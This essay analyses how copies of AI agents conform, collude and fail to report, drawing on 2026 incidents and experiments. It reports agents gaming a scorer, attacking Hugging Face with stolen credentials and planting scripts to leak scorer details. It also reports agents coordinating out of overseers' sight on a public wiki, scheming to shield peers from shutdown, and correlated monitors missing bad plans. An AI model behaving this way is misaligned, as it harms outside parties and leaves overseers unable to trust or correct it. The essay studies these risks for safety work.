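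This doesn't prove that they still believed it, because a model can represent a word without relying on it. The researchers then strengthened the right middle step inside the models that had given in. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. At least in the Qwen models, some of the agreement was probably superficial, so counting approvals can overstate how many instances would support a plan on their own.

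Conformity can also keep useful objections from reaching a group. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were split among them. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The models could explain that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they didn't act on this without a reminder.

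In a long conversation, an agent can stop representing the side it was assigned. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent negotiate for a customer and another for a seller in more than 2,500 conversations. Sometimes the customer's agent began to talk like the seller, for example by offering the hotel's own packages. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and began around the eighth turn on average. Reasoning models did it nearly as often as non-reasoning models (33% and 38%). Most of these conversations still ended in a deal, so a record of the final agreement would show approval but not that the agent had changed sides.

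Requiring agents to state their role in every reply reduced the rate to 9%. The researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude models, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst affected, so the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the overall average suggests. The models are also old now.

Asking a fresh instance about a plan without showing it the others' approvals would remove the pressure to conform, but it could also remove good reasons the others had given. A better test would show every instance the same arguments and vary only how many others appear to support them. If approval rises with the number of supporters, the extra approvals come from conformity. The copies of Gemma in the quiz would probably fail this test, since seeing answers to a question they hadn't been asked made them more willing to break the rule. Nobody asked them whether they thought sharing was acceptable,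 so their posting shows that they continued what others were doing, but not whether they endorsed it.

Seeing its own earlier verdict can keep an instance from giving in to the majority. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it, the rate at which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%. The rate also rose in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, but in Llama it fell from 90% to 71%. Software that shortens an agent's history could therefore turn a firm objection into an approval by leaving out the sentence in which the agent first objected.

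## What did agents do in 2026 when they found other agents' plans?

Researchers arranged for instances to see each other's work in the wiki quiz and the song experiment, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents arranged this themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise specifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag.

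OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all of them fetched software from the same internal store. Agents stuck on impossible exercises noticed that they could leave messages there for each other. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. On July 11, hundreds of these agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in all.

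### One idea, several inventors

The agent that founded the main board came up with the idea independently, unaware that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. The idea soon spread mainly by copying, and within three hours 53 agents had posted on the main board. The founder didn't realise how far its own messages had inspired them, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An instance in that position can mistake agents that followed its lead for independent support.

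More than one agent also invented personal mailboxes on the board. One agent announced a mailbox on the evening of July 9, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and agents working on the same exercise began to use it. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that.

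The agents also shared a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check how they had found each flag. They inferred this from the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the exercises, and METR believes they could have submitted these for full marks. But much of the board's later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about the imagined scorer and fool it. When instances of one model draw the same conclusion from the same document, their agreement adds little evidence that the conclusion is right.

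### A plan changes hands

About ten hours after the founder started the board, another agent came across it. This agent had the same exercise as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder had named itself PHASEONE10841, after the exercise. The newcomer called itself PHASEONE with a different ending, to distinguish itself, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects.

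The newcomer accepted at least some of this without checking it. It noted in its reasoning that it didn't need to inspect a certain piece of code because its "predecessor" already had. Along with the useful findings, the founder passed on the false belief that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags.

The newcomer then expanded the plan and looked for a method of cheating that would work for any exercise. To share the work, it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while the newcomer was active. Many recipients passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received a task that traced back to the newcomer.

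The trading agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* found a predecessor's choices already in their transcripts. This agent instead read the notes as a message from someone else, the kind of format in which Khullar and colleagues' models were less lenient, and it took up the plan anyway. It had an obvious reason to, since it faced the same exercise and the notes would save it work. It was less committed to plans that didn't help with this. During the attack on Hugging Face it sent out some assignments in the hope of finding a link to the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest when nobody found one. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.)

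### How many joined, and why

The participation rate depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those running ExploitGym | tens of thousands | under 4% |
| Those that used the main board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Those on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

Most of the agents in the top row never found the board, so they had no plan to accept or refuse. The 58% includes agents that may have finished before the attack began or arrived near its end. The figure for the 533 agents comes closest to measuring how agents respond to a plan they have seen, though METR warns that some of them may have taken part only briefly.

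Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that a method of attack worked, and then it rose rapidly. The agents may have been following precedent, but a working method is also a sensible reason to change projects, and the incident doesn't let us distinguish between these explanations.

METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

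| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

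Nearly all of the agents hoped to learn something relevant to their own exercise, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. An instance can adopt another's plan because they share a goal, even if it has no particular loyalty to its copies.

Loyalty seems to have mattered more in other projects on the board. To get information for the rest, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt at the exercise. One agent promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The agent that had promised the test seems to have run it, although METR isn't certain. But the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit. Other agents had already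 tried the idea, and later agents returned to it.

The labels in the table call for some caution because METR's investigators didn't have time to inspect them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them, and some of the attackers were instances of the same model. The investigators caught the labeling model making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model that adopts an agent's viewpoint might well exaggerate how much the agent cared about its peers, but there is less reason to expect it to invent an interest in the scorer for 97 of 100 agents.

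### Objections to the means

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether agents had mistaken the attack for an intended part of the exercise. It found none that had concluded this, and agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes only one agent that declined altogether. It found another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and decided to stay away. There were probably others, but METR gives no refusal rate, and the participation figures aren't enough to calculate one. If over 90% of the 533 agents joined, at most 53 didn't, and those may have been busy with something else or have finished their runs.

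More often, an agent objected to one step and carried on with the rest. One cited ethical risks and held back from an action that could have disrupted Hugging Face's running machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. METR gives almost the same name, 38148c, to the agent that found the first working credentials and the first successful method of attack. If the two are the same, a leader of the break-in thought that writing to a stranger went too far, which would mean that an instance can veto one step of a plan it supports.

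Most of the conflicts METR describes were about coordination. Agents developed conventions such as HOLD, a request to wait, and VETO. These sometimes worked. When the agent in charge of a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no veto and replaced the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned. At other times the conventions were a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal and took their silence as permission. Another found its work overwritten despite a hold and suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

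Agents on the board also rejected ideas based on evidence. After one agent tried a dangerous experiment and never reported back, others told everyone not to repeat it. When another agent's confident prediction failed, they quickly said so. Although the agents could disagree with each other, they rarely questioned whether they should be attacking a company at all.

### Telling a human

METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. It found three to six (less than 0.5%), and none of them alerted anyone. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach a person, but didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority even though its users were running the attack.

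Agents in another large group objected far more often. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and some discovered how to get credit by cheating. Nine exploited the trick, five hesitated and then joined them, and 24 refused and objected through public messages, bug reports or boycotts. The other 62 never noticed, so 63% of the 38 that knew objected. All 100 had the same weights, as tbreak points out, so identical weights don't guarantee a common response to a bad plan.

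Both groups had a rule against cheating, so the rule can't explain the difference between them. Under the ExploitGym instructions, agents would fail if they used anything but the named flaw, and the mathematics agents were threatened with zero credit. However, the models and tasks differed, and the mathematics agents had somewhere to file a complaint. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of the five mathematics agents that changed sides had seen its peers go unpunished and decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff".

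### Would other instances have joined?

The agents on OpenAI's board were an unusual sample. Most had found it while looking for a way to cheat, usually because their exercise was impossible. The 90% rate therefore mostly describes instances that had already abandoned the rules when they met others with the same problem. An instance with a solvable task might have read the same messages and returned to it.

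About 95% of the attackers were also instances of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release and calls highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol made up the other 5% or so. METR doesn't give a participation rate for each model, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A search for agents that had interacted with the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents joined (29%), compared with about 665 of the research model's 1,074 (62%). The gap could be partly an artefact, because the 5% is rounded and the Sol agents may have run at different times, but it is still a reason not to apply the research model's rate to other models.

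Training may also have contributed. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated strangers' requests as instructions. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May 2026. METR didn't investigate either point.

The 533 agents all read the same board, with the same history, so their decisions were not independent. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, separate groups of the same model settled on different favourites because their early choices differed. Agents on a second board might have followed another agent's proposal and never attacked anyone, or they might have attacked sooner.

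Missing data is a smaller problem, at least for the days METR studied. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and could link 99 to an agent in their collection. But OpenAI chose the dates, which exclude a later intrusion into its own systems. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thinks OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

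A more direct test would be to show the plan to fresh instances of the research model, without the board's messages, and ask whether they approve of it. METR had no access to the model. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it, and doesn't let its own researchers use it.

### The German wiki

On May 24, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other agents began leaving plans and answers for each other on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site about programming. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers discovered this in late August. The agents seem to have been working on timed web research tasks, and Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they shared answers to finish in time. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

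When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with titles starting with "ZZZ". The agents on OpenAI's internal board also began their messages with "zz", but probably for different reasons, rather than because both groups had found the same Schelling point. Their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put their messages at the top, and METR suggests that the founder may have got the idea from the name of a software repository it happened to see.

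Only the wiki's public posts are available, so it isn't possible to calculate rates like those for the internal board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several. Agents that read an answer and either refused to use it or silently copied it would have left no trace. Without seeing the agents' reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they knew they were breaking a rule.

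It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. They may have independently searched for wikis with the right weakness. Willison raises the possibility that training had rewarded earlier agents for using this wiki and so taught later ones where to look. In that case, knowledge of the site would have been stored in the weights, and new instances could have gone there without receiving any message.

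Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's have left each other plans. The law firm Steptoe reports that agents in separate runs of hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them using Claude Mythos 5, left messages for each other in a public code repository, and that later agents used the instructions they found there.

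## How much agreement does collusion need?

Fewer than 4% of the agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym joined the attack on Hugging Face, yet they ran their own commands on the company's servers. Other plans fail if a single instance refuses to take part. The protection that disagreement gives depends on how many instances a plan needs and whether the ones that disagree tell anyone.

A plan needs every instance when each controls something the others can't replace. Suppose 20 instances each keep a copy of a company's accounts, and an auditor compares all the copies. A forgery works only if all 20 make the same false entry. Many plans need far fewer instances. For example, one instance with access to a codebase can delete its failing tests. Even a plan with enough willing participants can fail if one instance that knows about it alerts someone who can stop it.

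If each of the 20 instances has a 90% chance of endorsing a plan, and they decide independently, all 20 endorse it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If they effectively share one verdict, all 20 endorse it 90% of the time. The table shows the chance of getting enough endorsements for this plan and for one that each instance has a 10% chance of endorsing.

| Endorsements needed, out of 20 | 90% each, independent | 90%, shared verdict | 10% each, independent | 10%, shared verdict |
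|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 90% | 88% | 10% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 90% | 4% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 90% | nearly 0% | 10% |
| 18 | 68% | 90% | nearly 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% | nearly 0% | 10% |

In the first column of results, two instances object on average, which is usually enough to stop a plan that needs every instance to agree but almost never enough to stop one that needs only 15. Independence can also help a bad plan, as the last two columns show. When only 10% of verdicts are favourable, independent instances will usually include at least one volunteer, while instances with a shared verdict produce one only 10% of the time.

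The result also depends on how many objectors report the plan. If every objector to the 90% plan reports it, the plan stays secret only when nobody objects, which happens 12% of the time. If the instances disagree just as much but only one objector in ten reports, each instance has a 1% chance of reporting and the plan stays secret 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Adding instances makes it harder to get all of them to agree but easier to find one that will volunteer. In the wiki quiz run by Tan and colleagues, one matching note was enough. They contrast this with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which larger groups coordinated worse because every agent had to select the same target in the same step.

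### Why correlation makes unanimity more likely

Suppose the 20 instances all face the same situation, and each instance's chance of endorsing the plan is 100% in half of the situations and 80% in the other half. The average is still 90%. All 20 endorse the plan every time in the first half and 1% of the time in the second (0.8²⁰), so they are unanimous 51% of the time, compared with 12% for independent instances.

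This works for any such mixture. If p is the chance of endorsement in a given situation, n instances all endorse with chance pⁿ. The curve of pⁿ bends upwards, so situations with a high p add more to its average than situations with a low p take away. With m as the average of p,

mⁿ ≤ average of pⁿ ≤ m.

The upper limit holds because pⁿ is never larger than p. The same argument applies to refusals, so shared causes also make it more likely that nobody joins. This is why a shared verdict lowers the chance of success for the plans in the table that need only one volunteer.

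A test on pairs can easily miss this. Two independent instances that each endorse a plan 90% of the time will agree with each other 82% of the time, compared with 84% for two instances from the mixture above. A researcher would need a large sample to detect that difference, even though a group of 20 from the mixture is about four times as likely to be unanimous.

The rule applies to correlation that comes from a shared cause. When instances divide up roles, one volunteering for a job can lead the others not to. Their choices are then negatively correlated, which makes unanimity less likely.

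### Where the correlation comes from

Instances of one model share weights, and they often share instructions too. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes these similarities with the example of a debate between two AIs, judged by a third. All three may have the same weights, but the two debaters also have similar prompts and contexts. The debaters would therefore probably agree about a plan more often than a debater and the judge would.

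Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured how weights and messages affect cheating. They put three instances of one model in a team and gave each a different coding task. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the written instructions, so code that followed the instructions couldn't pass them all. After all three instances had run their tests, a scripted fourth team member either told them that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", told them that it had left the bad test failing and why, or stayed silent.

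For some models, the message had no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in any condition, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Since the instructions were the same, the difference must come from the models. Sol's instances never read the message. Most had already written the expected wrong answer into their code before the fourth member spoke, and they submitted as soon as the tests passed.

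DeepSeek V4 Pro was less consistent, cheating 78% of the time when the fourth member was silent, 98% after the message about cheating and 45% after the honest one. Suppose a team is equally likely to hear either message, and its members are otherwise independent. All three would cheat 52% of the time, compared with 37% for three independent instances with the same average rate. If the rates stayed the same in a group of 20, all 20 would cheat 36% of the time, compared with 0.1% for independent instances. A single message that everyone reads can thus make unanimous cheating common in a group where it would otherwise almost never happen. The honest message also influences the other members, so an objector that speaks up can deprive a plan of more votes than its own.

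In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson describes another way agents could come to misbehave together, without exchanging messages. Many agents at an AI company work in the same codebase, so if something in it leads one agent to misbehave, it could affect all the others that read it. He argues that people underestimate such failures because they look for a model that pursues one bad goal everywhere, when a goal that appears only in certain contexts can spread just as widely if many instances share the context.

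### What silence from 700 agents implies

If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

METR found no agent that alerted a person. If the agents decided independently and were equally likely to report, each agent's chance of reporting would have to be under about 0.4% for there to be at least a 5% chance of none of them reporting. So either agents of this kind almost never report in such a situation, or their decisions were linked.

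The silence would be much less informative if the agents' decisions were linked. If each agent had a 2% chance of reporting in half of all such incidents and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 1%, but half of the incidents would end without a report. In an estimate of how often agents report in general, 700 agents that share a reason for staying quiet count as little more than one observation.

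The agents did share at least one such reason, since they had no obvious person to tell. A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. If each agent had a 1% chance of trying to report but only one attempt in ten got through, the chance of at least one effective report from 700 agents would fall to 50%.

Agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment could report cheating easily, because each finished its task by writing to the user. In teams where the fourth member admitted cheating, Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 90% of its final reports, or 97% when told that a human auditor would review the team's chat. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 87% either way, and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Even a 20% rate would expose most plans in a large group, since 20 independent instances would produce at least one report 99% of the time.

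Some of the low reporting rates have explanations other than loyalty to a peer. Sol's instances hadn't read the confession, so they had nothing to report. Most instances of the other four models had cheated themselves, which may have made them reluctant to raise the subject. The high Claude rates come from instances that had done nothing wrong and were reporting one stranger's shortcut. Those rates don't measure how often an instance would report a scheme it had joined, which is the situation the 700 agents were in.

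A motive shared by every instance would also lower all the reporting rates at once. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research in which models schemed to keep other models from being shut down. An instance with that tendency might not report its peers if it expected them to be shut down as a result, even if it disliked what they were doing.

### Recruiting only the willing

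An average over all instances is also only valid if nobody chooses which ones take part. A recruiter can keep asking until it has enough volunteers. If 1% of instances would agree to a plan that needs five, a recruiter that can approach 1,000 of them has a 97% chance of finding at least five, and every instance in that group would endorse the plan.

Each approach carries a risk, because the instance might report the recruiter. Let a be the chance that an instance agrees and w the chance that it reports, and suppose the rest refuse quietly. If the recruiter asks one instance at a time and has an unlimited supply, the chance of gaining k recruits before the first report is

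(a / (a + w))ᵏ.

Quiet refusals drop out of the formula because they only delay the recruiter. If each instance has a 1% chance of joining (a) and a 1% chance of reporting (w), the recruiter has only a 3% chance of getting five volunteers before anyone reports it. That chance rises to 62% if w falls to 0.1%, or if a rises to 10% while w stays at 1%. Making instances less likely to join therefore helps only if their chance of reporting doesn't fall by the same factor or more.

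Agents on OpenAI's internal message board recruited selectively for the experiments that could ruin a participant's own attempt, and they needed only one success, however many agents failed or refused. The agent that had taken over the founder's notes assigned long-running agents to recruit those with little computing budget left, which had less to lose. One project needed a volunteer to plant a script that would send back information after the volunteer had submitted its work and shut down. Many attempts failed on July 10. Early the next day a recruit succeeded, with help from half a dozen other agents, and its script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

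Besides agents with little to lose, recruiters persuaded one that still had a very large budget. It worried about giving up its chance, but agreed after reasoning that its prospects were probably already close to zero.

A group can also form without a recruiter. The board drew agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, which Anderson suggests may explain why there is no evidence that any tried to report or stop the attack. Suppose 5% of instances are inclined to cheat and endorse a certain plan 90% of the time, while the rest endorse it 2% of the time. The average endorsement rate across all instances is about 6%, but if only the first group finds the meeting place, the rate there is 90%.

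Recruiters can choose how to describe a plan as well as which instances to approach. Zeng and Rudzicz found that a neutral description can turn refusals into acceptances. A plan's designer can also hide the plan from most of the instances that carry it out. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude instances then performed. Those instances didn't know about the campaign, so they couldn't object to it, whatever their views on espionage.

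### Is variation between instances a safeguard?

Some AI safety researchers expect that, in systems close to human ability, a few instances of a model may scheme (pursue forbidden goals while pretending to cooperate) even as many equally capable instances try to help. All the instances would have the same weights, but differences in their contexts would lead some to scheme. Whether such a mixture is safer than a model whose instances all behave alike depends on whether a few honest instances can do more good than a few schemers can do harm.

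*Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* discusses this question for groups of different models, though two of its suggestions for creating variety, different system prompts and added randomness, would also work with one model. It represents the chance of catastrophe as c·xᵃ, where x is the share of AIs that scheme, c is that chance if all of them scheme, and a sets the shape of the curve. The chance stays low until schemers are common if a is above 1, but the first few schemers account for most of it if a is below 1.

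The post then supposes that training produces a scheming system with chance s, and that each AI independently departs from the rest with chance f. In a large group, the chance of catastrophe is

s·c·(1−f)ᵃ + (1−s)·c·fᵃ.

The table uses s = 10% and c = 1, so catastrophe is certain if all the AIs scheme. The last column instead shows the case where exactly a tenth of the AIs always scheme.

| Shape of the danger | All scheme or none do (f = 0) | A tenth depart from the rest (f = 0.1) | A tenth always scheme |
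|---|---|---|---|
| Low until schemers are common (a = 3) | 10% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Proportional (a = 1) | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| High with only a few (a = 0.5) | 10% | 38% | 32% |

The first and last columns have the same average share of schemers, so comparing them shows the effect of variation alone. Variation nearly removes the danger in the top row and triples it in the bottom row. In the middle column, variation also raises the average share of schemers from 10% to 18%, because it adds a few schemers to every group that would otherwise have had none. Adding randomness to a model that is probably honest can therefore backfire. According to the post, even in the favourable case, more variety does harm beyond a certain point.

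Its author expects danger to follow the top row because one honest AI is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than one schemer is to cause it. An honest AI could warn people, expose the signals schemers use to coordinate, point out flaws they have hidden in code, or show abilities they are concealing. But one schemer could copy itself to an outside server, leak secrets, blackmail someone or sabotage research. The post says corrupting 5% of the work might be enough to sabotage some kinds of research. The author considers leaks, blackmail and sabotage the strongest objections but hopes ordinary security measures can contain them.

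The incidents and experiments of 2026 give this optimism limited support. The Claude models in Ozer and colleagues' teams behaved much as the argument requires, and so did the 24 agents that objected to cheating in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, though 14 others cheated. During the attack on Hugging Face, the large number of agents helped the attackers more than the defenders. If each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way in, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will succeed. The chance of at least one warning is the same if each agent has a 1% chance of reporting. But agents could share a discovery with hundreds of others by posting it on the board, while a warning had to reach a person outside.

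Variation probably protects best against plans that need many informed participants, provided each of them can easily reach someone with the power to act. It protects much less against a theft or break-in that a few volunteers can carry out, and refusing to take part isn't enough to stop one. The one agent known to have declined the attack on Hugging Face alerted nobody, and the attack continued without it.

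## Can disagreement between instances expose a bad plan?

Before a plan goes ahead, a developer can show it to several fresh instances that can't see each other's verdicts, and treat any objection as a warning. The developer then doesn't have to rely on instances to report a bad plan unprompted. The fresh instances also read the plan as someone else's work, which should avoid the self-attribution bias that makes a model judge its own work more leniently.

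Suppose each instance flags a bad plan with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.02. If five instances judge independently, all five miss a bad plan 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so at least one flags it 83% of the time. At least one flags a good plan 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). The table compares this rule, which counts a plan as flagged if any instance flags it, with some others. Its last column assumes that 1% of plans are bad.

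| Rule | Bad plans caught | Good plans flagged | Share of flagged plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 2% | 13% |
| Five independent judges, any objection | 83% | 10% | 8% |
| Five independent judges, at least two objections | 47% | 0.4% | 55% |
| Five independent judges, majority vote | 16% | under 0.01% | over 95% |
| Five judges that share all their errors | 30% | 2% | 13% |

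Checking every plan that any judge objects to catches most bad plans, but it also means checking about eleven good plans for each bad one. A majority vote catches fewer bad plans than a single judge, because each judge is more likely to miss a bad plan than to flag it. With judges this weak, a lone objection deserves attention even when the other judges approve the plan.

If the five instances share all their errors, they always give the same verdict, so four of them add nothing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same problem for judges that give scores, where an error common to all of them shifts their average without producing any disagreement.

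Real instances fall in between. Suppose every instance has a 60% chance of flagging each plan in the same half of the bad plans, and never flags the rest. Each still catches 30% of bad plans on average, but five together catch only 49%, and a thousand would catch 50%. Adding instances can't expose a plan that none of them would flag. The correlation between two instances' verdicts on the same plan, r, is 0.43 in this example.

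### Semantic entropy and consistent errors

Researchers have used disagreement between samples for several years to find factual errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belonged together if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In the simplest version of the method, the semantic entropy is

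−Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all now old, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a measure that also counted differences in wording gave 69%.

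The method works for errors that vary from sample to sample. For example, when asked what a certain drug targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar one. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception, reasons badly in a systematic way or lies in pursuit of a reward. The last of these could easily produce a plan to delete failing tests, and every instance under the same pressure to pass the tests might then defend the plan.

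*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model made at temperature zero and repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among samples, distinguished these errors from right answers about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse, although it worked well on other errors. The poor result was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected the errors for showing no disagreement. Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, so disagreement would reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

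Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated independent samples from a model that had a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement between samples when the most common answer was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 samples came from 53 people who had each written their own prompts, so differences between prompts may explain much of the remaining agreement.

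This supports assuming that each instance flags a plan independently, with a probability that depends on the plan, as in the example where instances never flagged half of the bad plans. The paper describes agreement as "graded evidence, not certification". Five approvals make it less likely that a plan is one the model usually flags, but they can't rule out a bad plan that the model never flags.

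Giving judges the author's notes along with the plan could make a bad plan harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that immediately followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. Once a false claim is in the context, a model may be quite consistent about what it says next. If a plan depends on a mistaken premise, fresh instances that receive the premise with the plan may all accept it. Judges might do better with the original task and evidence than with the author's account of them.

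Untrusted monitoring, in which one copy of an untrusted model checks another copy's work, has the same weakness. It gives little protection if both copies would overlook the same thing.

### Would a different model notice?

A developer could also ask a different model, which helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The plain agreement rate is misleading for this purpose, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for it:

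CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so expected agreement is about 65%. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would.

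Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher marks are deserved, since a model similar to an accurate judge is probably accurate too. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

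They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models' mistakes were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, checking a plan with a second developer's model offers less protection today than it did then.

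### What a panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 measured what these shared mistakes do to a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes.

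A panel of copies of one model is less useful than a panel of different models, because copies are more likely to make the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. At 0.68, even a very large panel of copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

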